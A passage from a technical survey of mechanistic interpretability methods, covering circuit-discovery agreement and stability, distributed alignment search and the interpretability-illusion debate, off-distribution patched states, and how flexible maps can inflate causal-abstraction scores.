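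In Llama-3.2-3B, which has many more heads, the IOI circuit shared an average of 28 components with another task's circuit, for an index of about 0.31. If circuits of the same composition were otherwise random, the index would be about 0.17. Some of the overlap is therefore not due to chance, but comparing the index with 0.05 would overstate how much.

The methods' low agreement also has a cause unrelated to their accuracy. The study computed the RelP gradient on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to denoising, while EAP-IG averages over points between the two prompts. Switching between noising and denoising can by itself change the ranking of a model's heads considerably, so the methods might disagree even if each estimated its own quantity perfectly.

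### Consistency and specificity

The researchers then tested whether these circuits describe their tasks. They measured *consistency* as the share of a single prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit. They measured *necessity* by zeroing the circuit's activations and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating a random set of the same size and composition. The *specificity gap* is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is ablated. They took all three measurements for both whole components and individual MLP neurons.

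| Circuit and method | Consistency (median) | Necessity (mean, as a share of normal accuracy) | Specificity gap (mean, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent but barely specific to their tasks. When circuits are found with EAP-IG, ablating the addition circuit harms performance on indirect object identification (IOI) about as much as ablating the IOI circuit does. A researcher who tested only the IOI circuit on IOI prompts would see a large drop in performance and might conclude that this circuit was the mechanism for IOI.

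A gap near zero could mean that the tasks rely on the same components, or that the ablation damages the model so badly that every task fails. The second explanation is plausible for the Gemma models, where the ablation removes 23 of 26 MLP blocks. The necessity scores for these models are also doubtful, because a control set of the same composition would need 23 MLP blocks from outside the circuit and only three exist. Replacing activations with their means instead of zero raised the EAP-IG gap only to 1.6 points.

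By contrast, ablating a neuron circuit damages its own task far more than other tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons on a typical prompt's list belong to the task's circuit. The researchers found much the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B when they used *sparse autoencoder features*, which are learned directions, a few of which combine to represent each activation. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

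IOI is an exception that helps explain the pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. The researchers conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. Keeping only the features that recur across prompts can therefore discard those that produce the answer.

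Components shared between tasks can also have a general function. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. One of the three heads, 4.10, directs 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Head 15.18 attends mostly to the prompt itself, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in IOI. A head like this may well mediate both behaviours, but finding it in both circuits doesn't show that the model solves the two tasks in the same way.

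Addition is the clearest case of a task-specific component circuit. Removing only the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. So whole components can be specific to a task, at least for arithmetic in small models.

### Gradient methods against real patches

EAP-IG and RelP both multiply a difference in activations by a gradient, so they can agree because they share the same errors. A method that actually patches activations is a more independent check. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), for example, goes through the model's connections one at a time, replaces each with its corrupted value and deletes it if the output barely changes.

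*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models grade text, for example by rating how well one sentence follows from another. It compares ACDC with two gradient methods. The paper's main method, PEAP, is a version of attribution patching that tracks connections between token positions. The other gradient method, LRPEAP, differs only in using RelP's modified gradient. The table gives the overlap between the top 200 connections (edges) each method found for the sentence-rating task, and between the components those edges join.

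| Model | Methods | Overlap of edges | Overlap of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PEAP and LRPEAP | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PEAP and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LRPEAP and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-3-12B | PEAP and LRPEAP | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | PEAP and ACDC | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | LRPEAP and ACDC | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The gradient methods agree with each other much more than either agrees with ACDC, especially about edges. All the scores are above chance. Feldhus and colleagues used as their threshold the overlap that only 1% of pairs of random edge sets exceeded. The overlap between PEAP and ACDC was 11 times this threshold for edges in Qwen, but only 1.5 times for components. The comparison used 10 pairs of prompts because ACDC is slow, so the exact scores are uncertain.

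Agreement on particular heads is more convincing. In Gemma-3-12B, PEAP found three heads (45.3, 46.12 and 47.7) that took part both when the model rated a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5 and when it answered yes or no. LRPEAP's corresponding list included all three, but it contained 31 heads, so it confirms that these three matter but not that they are the only ones that do.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the partial overlap to redundancy, meaning that several sets of connections can do the same job. ACDC is particularly likely to pick one set among several. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC can delete the one it tests first, but must then keep the other. A gradient method scores both without deleting either. If redundancy is the explanation, the different circuits should all do the task well, and low overlap alone cannot show that they do.

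### New samples and new wording

We can't expect a method's results to match another method's more closely than they match its own results on similar prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), found that the circuit-finding method EAP-IG returns substantially different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution or paraphrase the existing ones.

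Feldhus and colleagues tested how much PEAP's circuits depend on the sample of prompts by splitting their prompts into random halves and tracing a circuit on each. On a grammar-judgment task, the two circuits' top 100 edges had an overlap of 0.76 in Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.35 in Gemma-3-12B. PEAP and LRPEAP had an overlap of 0.41 in Qwen and 0.28 in Gemma on the same task, but those scores used 200 edges, so the comparison is rough. Still, the methods seem to disagree in Qwen for reasons that more data would not fix, whereas much of the disagreement in Gemma could be sampling noise.

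Some of the instability comes from how EAP-IG computes its scores. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, as though the activation changed at a steady rate between the two prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the gradient at each step between the prompts by the activation's change in that step, then add the results to get a quantity called *conductance*.

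EAP-IG and conductance can rank the same components differently. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two branches, and its input x moves from 0 to 1. Branch A has activation x³ and contributes the square of that activation, so patching A changes the output by 1. Branch B has activation x and contributes 0.7x, so patching B changes the output by 0.7. EAP-IG scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.7, which reverses their order, while conductance gives 1 and 0.7, matching the patching effects. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of this kind, but the proof doesn't cover branches that interact. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, their method's circuits were at least as stable as those of EAP-IG, and often more so.

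Changing the wording of a prompt can change which circuit is found. When Feldhus and colleagues reworded an instruction, the new circuits had an overlap of 0.54 to 0.75 with the originals, about the same as circuits found from two halves of the same data. When they also renamed labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence" to "Input", the overlap fell to between 0.42 and 0.56.

Wu and colleagues found a sharper split in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. They traced a circuit for each prompt, and the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with high overlap within each group and almost none between them. They argue that a model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

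The templates may explain part of this split. In some, the noun that changes between the clean and corrupted prompts comes early, as in "The key from the cabinets". In others it is the last word, as in "The cabinets that the key". Attention heads have to carry the noun's number forward in the first case but not in the second, where the noun is already at the position that produces the verb. Different circuits would then be the correct result, because the label "subject–verb agreement" would cover two different problems.

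### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap does not prove that two circuits work differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, added a mixed condition, and ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each condition. The expected overlap in the table follows from the formula for random sets.

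| Model | Edges kept | Expected by chance | Same band, new sample | Different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The largest model's circuits overlap about 27 times as much as random ones would, compared with about 4 times for the smallest model, even though the raw scores make the largest model look the least stable. In every model, circuits from the same band are slightly but statistically clearly more alike than circuits from different bands. From this alone, a researcher might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

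Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore tested what the differing edges do. They started with the edges found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured how much accuracy rose. Specialised edges should mainly raise accuracy on the words used to find them, but the other conditions gained, on average, 81 to 97% as much as the condition the edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's performance.

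The same tests did detect a real difference in small transformers trained to copy under one cue and to answer from memory under another, where the circuits differed in function as well as structure. Most of the variation between circuits on the copying task therefore seems to come from the search, which keeps different edges from a common pool on different runs. The results concern only edges between whole components, so the model could still treat rare words differently inside a head or at particular positions.

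This kind of test can also show whether methods that disagree have found redundant circuits that work equally well. In the same study, circuits from gradient methods had an overlap of 0.28 to 0.60 with those from ACDC, but the circuits did not all work equally well. In models above 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2 to 15%. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that ranking edges independently can keep an edge while dropping the one that feeds it, which leaves disconnected pieces.

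## Interventions that succeed through a pathway the model does not use

Researchers have mostly patched whole components or single neurons, but a model may not store a variable in either. A head's output may carry a name, its position and other variables, each spread over many neurons. Patching the head swaps all of these variables, while patching one neuron swaps only part of several. Many researchers therefore patch *directions*, which are fixed weighted combinations of neurons, and train these directions to produce the effect they are looking for. However, training can also find a direction that produces the effect through a pathway the model does not normally use.

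### Patching a direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example of why neurons can be the wrong unit. A network receives two inputs, each 1 (true) or 0 (false), and reports whether both are true. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

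The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose a researcher believes that h₁ stores the first input. Copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should then change the answer to "true", but the sum only reaches 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. If the researcher undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer changes to "true". The network stores the first input along a direction that mixes both units.

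To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher computes

patched state = base state + (p_source − p_base) · v,

where the base is the run being changed, the source is the run supplying the new value, and p is the state's coordinate along v (its dot product with v). Everything at right angles to v stays as it was in the base run.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such directions by training:

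1. Write down an algorithm that the network might follow, with named variables such as "which name comes first".
2. Choose a site and decide how many directions the variable may occupy. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the state there.
3. Run the network on a base and a source prompt. Rotate both states, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the later layers compute as usual.
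4. Compare the network's answer with the answer the algorithm gives when the same variable takes its source value. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer, and leave the network's own weights fixed.
5. Repeat over many pairs, then measure the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patches after which the network gives the predicted answer.

In one DAS experiment, a small network was given two pairs of objects and had to judge whether both pairs contained matching objects or neither did. DAS found directions for the two comparisons with an accuracy of 100%, whereas the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%. But the DAS training objective rewards only the final answer, so it does not distinguish between pathways that produce the same answer.

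### An unread unit and an idle one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that simply copies its input. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Unit h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. Unit h₂ would affect the output, but it is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input's effect to the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1.

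| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the last row, v is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source state's coordinate along v is 5/√2 and the base state's is 1/√2, so the difference is 4/√2. Multiplying this by v adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state, and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5.

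The patch works because v combines h₁ and h₂. Of the two, only h₁ differs between the runs and only h₂ affects the output, so patching along v changes the output by using the difference in h₁ to move h₂. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ *causally disconnected* and h₂ *dormant*. If v makes an angle α with h₁, the patch moves h₂ by cos α · sin α times the difference in h₁. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, so optimising v for a larger effect favours an equal mixture of the two units.

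### The same effect in GPT-2

An MLP block in GPT-2 small expands its 768 inputs into 3,072 hidden values, and an output matrix then compresses these back to 768. At least 2,304 of the hidden layer's 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the block's output. Any direction in the hidden layer splits into a read part, which the output matrix passes on, and an unread part, which it discards.

In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write a position signal that the name movers in layers 9 and 10 read. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this signal at the last token, training one direction in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts that differed only in the order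 of the first two names, and tested the directions on names and sentence templates not used in training.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unread part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
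| Its read part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A 100% fall in the logit difference would give the two names equal logits on average. Patching the learned MLP direction removes almost half of the difference, but patching the whole hidden layer, which includes that direction, makes the model slightly more confident in the right name.

As a first check, Makelov and colleagues drop the unread part of the direction and patch again. If the model normally used the direction, this should change the effect little, since later layers never receive the unread part. The effect falls from 46.7% to 13.5% in the MLP block, but only from 140.7% to 127.5% in the residual stream. Every part of the residual stream is read by at least one later head, so for that comparison they count as read only what the three name movers use to direct their attention.

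The second check compares how much ordinary prompts vary along each part. The two name orders are much further apart along the unread part of the MLP direction than along the read part, just as inputs to the toy network are much further apart along h₁ than along h₂. The parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal lengths the toy calculation predicts. Makelov and colleagues also examined the block's output along the direction that steers the name movers. This output hardly depends on name order in normal runs but depends strongly on it after the patch.

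The residual stream direction passes further tests. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a direction that the researchers derived separately, from what shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. The similarity is typically about 0.03 for random directions. Everything that later layers read from the last token position also passes through the residual stream there. The direction has a larger effect than the whole state, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) attributes most such excesses to the training objective.

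Allowing more dimensions does not remove the problem. With 100 dimensions instead of one, patching the MLP block lowered the logit difference by 62% and flipped 13% of the answers.

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in factual recall. A shorter version of the study, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), reports tests on GPT-2 XL using 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, covering 8 relations. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP block at the subject's last token. Patching along it often changed the model's answer to that of the other fact. The effect disappeared when they removed the unread part of the direction, and patching the whole hidden layer barely changed the logits. The difference between the two subjects' states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the unread part and 0.4 with the read part.

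### Why such directions should be common

Suppose one component writes a variable into the residual stream and a much later component reads it. Every MLP block in between also receives the variable, so its hidden layer will vary with it, partly along directions that the block's output matrix ignores. The output matrix can usually write in any direction of the residual stream, so some other hidden direction will write exactly what the later component reads. Patching along the sum of these two hidden directions works like the toy patch, whatever the block normally does.

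Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of the layer 8 MLP block with random ones. They trained a direction in the random block's hidden layer and added the change it produced to the output of the real block. This lowered the logit difference more than the original MLP direction did. A random block has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch can't by itself show that a block has learned to carry their positions.

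Geiger and colleagues had found a related effect when they applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A larger layer contains more accidental structure that the search can use.

### Whether these effects are illusions

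Makelov and colleagues call the effect an *interpretability illusion*. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that the effect will be common but reject the name. Atticus Geiger, first author of the DAS paper, co-wrote both the reply and the shorter version of the original study.

Their main argument is geometric. A network's inputs produce only some of the possible hidden states, and nothing in training requires those states to avoid dimensions that the next layer ignores. A good representation will therefore usually have a part that the next layer does not read, and a researcher who wants to know how the network represents a variable should look for the whole representation. By this argument, a large unread part is no reason to dismiss a direction.

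Wu and colleagues support this by applying the first check to h₃, the only unit that mediates the toy network's behaviour. The read part of h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2) and the unread part is (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching 5 into 1 along the read part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the check wrongly rejects h₃.

That figure depends on how Wu and colleagues scale the direction. The patch formula needs a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Stretching it to length 1 restores the output to 5. They write that this rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it removes it. The check still can't separate the two explanations here, because a single output has only one read direction, and after rescaling the mixture of h₁ and h₂ passes too. In GPT-2, where the block writes 768 values, the check can distinguish directions, and the original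 experiments did rescale.

A second argument is that the toy network has more than one correct description. Take new axes along h₁ + h₂ and h₂ − h₁, and keep h₃. The same network then computes

output = x − x + x,

with one term from each axis. Patching the first axis changes the first x to 5 and gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the supposedly idle route carries the input all along, and another route cancels it. Makelov and colleagues agree about the toy network. In their own rotated version, the mixture of h₁ and h₂ does all the work, and h₃ becomes a combination of an unread direction and a dormant one.

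They reply that a rotation of this kind in a transformer would have to mix the activations of an MLP block with the residual stream that bypasses it. They think there is good reason to keep the two separate, because heads and MLP blocks seem to do different kinds of work. They concede that the layer 8 block could contain two real position signals that cancel, but think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in every MLP block between a component that writes to the residual stream and one that reads from it. The negative name movers show that some cancellation does occur in GPT-2, but it is partial and happens only between whole heads.

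Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence:

- The MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets about 92% of the prompts right. They would count this as DAS failing to find anything.
- A percentage fall in logit difference can be large when nothing important changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves.
- The spread of activity along a direction is only a correlation, and neurons that correlate strongly with a concept can have little effect on the output.
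- In factual recall, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. It may have learned only to return the other fact's answer.

The second point is weak for IOI. The average logit difference there is about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7% would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads share the position signal, so one component can matter a great deal without changing the model's answer. The last point is serious for factual recall, and the shorter version of the study reports that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. That point doesn't apply to the IOI directions, which worked on new names and a new template.

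The two groups largely agree about where the position signal is. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, interchange intervention accuracy was about 11% in the residual stream before layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output and 69% in the residual stream after it. Accuracy in the hidden layer of the MLP block was 4%. They conclude that attention writes the signal and that the MLP block carries hardly any of it.

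Researchers still disagree about whether a direction whose effect normally cancels belongs to the mechanism, and whether they may choose axes that ignore the boundaries between components. More patching of the same direction cannot settle either question. The whole-layer patch and the results with random weights are both evidence against the narrower claim that GPT-2 uses the layer 8 MLP block to pass on name positions, and they are stronger evidence than the size of the direction's unread part. Patching the learned direction lowers the logit difference, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction.

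### Patched states that no input produces

A patch that copies the whole state at a site produces a state that some input also produces, but a patch that copies only part of the state can combine values that never occur together. Wu and colleagues' claim that interchange interventions, by construction, operate on the states that inputs produce is therefore true of whole-state patches but not of all partial ones. Every natural state of the toy network has the form (x, 0, x). Patching the mixture gives (3, 2, 1), and even patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5). No input produces either state.

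Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates between natural states almost unavoidably produces some states outside the natural set. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc, although both original points lie on its edge. Swaps always stay within a set only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes has this property. Some swaps must therefore leave any other convex shape, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens or whether it matters.

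Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move a model's states:

- adding the average difference between two conditions, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct;
- replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, in the same model;
- patching with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to use, in a 7-billion-parameter model.

Grant and colleagues compared the altered states with natural ones using the *earth mover's distance*, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud have to move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance exceeded the baseline distance between natural states and other natural states. They stress that this alone does not invalidate the methods or the claims based on them.

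### When an unnatural state matters

Grant and colleagues call a divergence *harmless* when it doesn't affect the computation that the claim is about. The simplest case is a change that doesn't affect the next layer's output. Another is a change in a value's size when later layers depend only on its sign. A divergence is *pernicious* when it activates a dormant pathway, which they call a *hidden pathway*.

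The same patched state can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. In the toy network, the patched state (3, 2, 1) gives the same output as the natural state (5, 0, 5), so the difference between them is harmless for a claim about the output alone. It is pernicious for a claim about which units carry the input, because h₂ is 2 in the patched state and 0 in every natural one.

Grant and colleagues give a second example without any training. A layer receives four values (a, b, c, d) and computes three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

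- u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural states, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to a class B state should turn it into a class A state.

| State | Values | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
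| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works entirely through u₃, which is zero on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the classifications would conclude that both patches confirm the same hypothesis.

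One proposed safeguard is to move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states and see whether the effect survives. Here the effect disappears, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that divergence caused it. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both patches, and its total is 0. The safeguard therefore also rejects the second patch, even though that patch activated only u₁, which class A inputs normally use. An average of natural states need not be natural. Recording which units switch on only after the patch, which Grant and colleagues also suggest, distinguishes the two patches.

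A pernicious divergence can also go undetected until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, whose score depends on u₃ and on a separate context value. When the context value is low, the network still assigns the first patched state to class A. It switches to class C once the context value passes 0.75, whereas natural states would need a value above 1.25 to switch. A test using only low context values would miss this difference, and nobody can test every context.

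### Keeping patches close to natural states

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the problem by changing what DAS optimises. For each patch, they collect natural states in which the variables already have the values that the patch is meant to produce. They average these to get a target, h_CL (CL stands for *counterfactual latent*), and penalise the distance between the patched state ĥ and the target:

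L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

They multiply this by a weight ε and add it to the usual DAS loss. In the toy network, the target for patching 5 into 1 is (5, 0, 5). The loss would favour the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 over the mixture of h₁ and h₂, because that direction reproduces the target exactly. The direction would not isolate h₃, because h₁ naturally varies with h₃. This fits Wu and colleagues' point that a natural representation can have an unread part.

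With a small ε, the added loss brought patched states closer to natural ones in the 7-billion-parameter model without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that applies only to the learned directions, on artificial data with two known variables. Used alone, it reduced the earth mover's distance along those variables from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also transferred better to classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, the distance on the training classes explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new ones.

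The method needs natural examples of every combination of values that a patch might produce, so the researcher has to name the variables beforehand. It also penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not rule it out. To measure how often a check detects hidden pathways, researchers need models in which they have planted one themselves.

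## How training an intervention can inflate its effect

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction to produce the answers that an algorithm predicts, so a high score may reflect the training as well as the model. How much the training contributes depends on the training objective and on how flexible the trained map is.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The theory behind DAS is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables still holds after matching interventions on both. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds this map from an *alignment*, which divides the network's units into groups, assigns one group to each variable and leaves the rest unassigned. A function for each assigned group turns its activations into the variable's value. DAS does the same with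 rotated coordinates instead of single neurons.

In the previous section's task with two pairs of objects, the network has to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm computes L (whether the first pair matches) and R (whether the second pair matches), then answers "true" if L and R are equal.

| Run of the algorithm | Objects | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
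| Base | A, A, B, C | true | false | false |
| Source | D, E, F, F | false | true | false |
| Base, with L from the source | A, A, B, C | false | false | true |

Both ordinary runs give "false", but the algorithm predicts "true" after the swap. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, using the coordinates assigned to L. If the network also outputs "true", the patch counts as a success towards the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers should measure this accuracy on input pairs held out of training. Guessing would score about 50% here.

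It is much easier for an algorithm to match a network on ordinary inputs than under interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its hidden units are max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and its output is half their sum. They summarise it as an algorithm that checks which number is larger, storing the result in the first two units, and then outputs that number. On the input (7, 3) the units are 4, 0 and 10, and on (2, 5) they are 0, 3 and 7. Copying the first two units from the second run into the first gives (0 + 3 + 10)/2 = 6.5, but the algorithm would output 3. Geiger and colleagues present the algorithm as an exact abstraction of the network, but it fails this swap because the two units also encode the size of the difference, which affects the output.

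*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. The alignment specifies those locations, and in DAS the alignment is partly learned.

### With a flexible enough map, any algorithm fits

DAS restricts its map to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any invertible function from a layer's states to a new set of coordinates. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

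- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different states.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network itself gets the task right.

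These are weak conditions. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in a language model whose final layer can't make every token the top answer, but this seems to be rare.

The proof turns the map into a lookup table. Suppose the map gives the base state the code (17, 17) and the source state the code (42, 42), so that each coordinate alone identifies its input. Swapping the first coordinate produces (42, 17), which is not the code of any input. This code still identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The inverse map can therefore do the algorithm's computation itself, by sending (42, 17) to an otherwise unused state from which the network gives that answer.

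Such a map can exist without training being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and trained that. On the matching task, they reached over 80% accuracy with a small network whose weights were random. On IOI, they tested a one-variable algorithm that records whether the giver is the first or the second name. Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and random weights matched this algorithm perfectly or almost perfectly. As with the random MLP block in the previous section, the score can't reflect anything the models had learned. These models also can't do the task, so they fail the theorem's last condition, and the experiments show a case that the proof doesn't cover.

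The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including those before that step.

In their main experiments, Sutter and colleagues kept test sentences out of training but let the names recur, which proved too lenient. When they instead trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it still worked perfectly on the trained version of the 410-million-parameter model but failed on the random version. The map for the random model had apparently learned something about particular names.

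In practice, even a flexible map can fail to fit an algorithm. One algorithm for the matching task stores the first object itself, rather than whether it matches the second. It scored about 50% with every kind of map. The flexible map could fit this algorithm on 1,000 training examples, with over 99% accuracy, but not on the full training set of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small to represent the function that their proof describes.

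### What a linear map assumes

The obvious reply is to keep the map linear, since a rotation has no room for a lookup table. One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments shows that a linear map can tell algorithms apart. They used a task with two equivalent formulas:

(P and Q) or (Q and R) = Q and (P or R).

Here P, Q and R each stand for whether a pair of objects matches. One algorithm computes the two brackets on the left, and the other computes Q and the bracket on the right. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables and another to store the second's. With linear maps, the algorithm each network had learned scored about 100%, while the other scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks.

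This result favours linear maps by design, because the training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons. A network that learns a task without such guidance might store its variables differently. Restricting the map to be linear assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks encode each variable along fixed directions. If that is false for some variable, a linear map will miss it, and the low score will reflect the limits of the map more than the workings of the network.

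In the ordinary matching network, for example, the accuracy of linear maps for L and R fell sharply at the third layer, whereas non-linear maps scored nearly 100% there. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the network still held L and R in a non-linear form, or had already combined them into the answer and the non-linear maps reconstructed them from other information.

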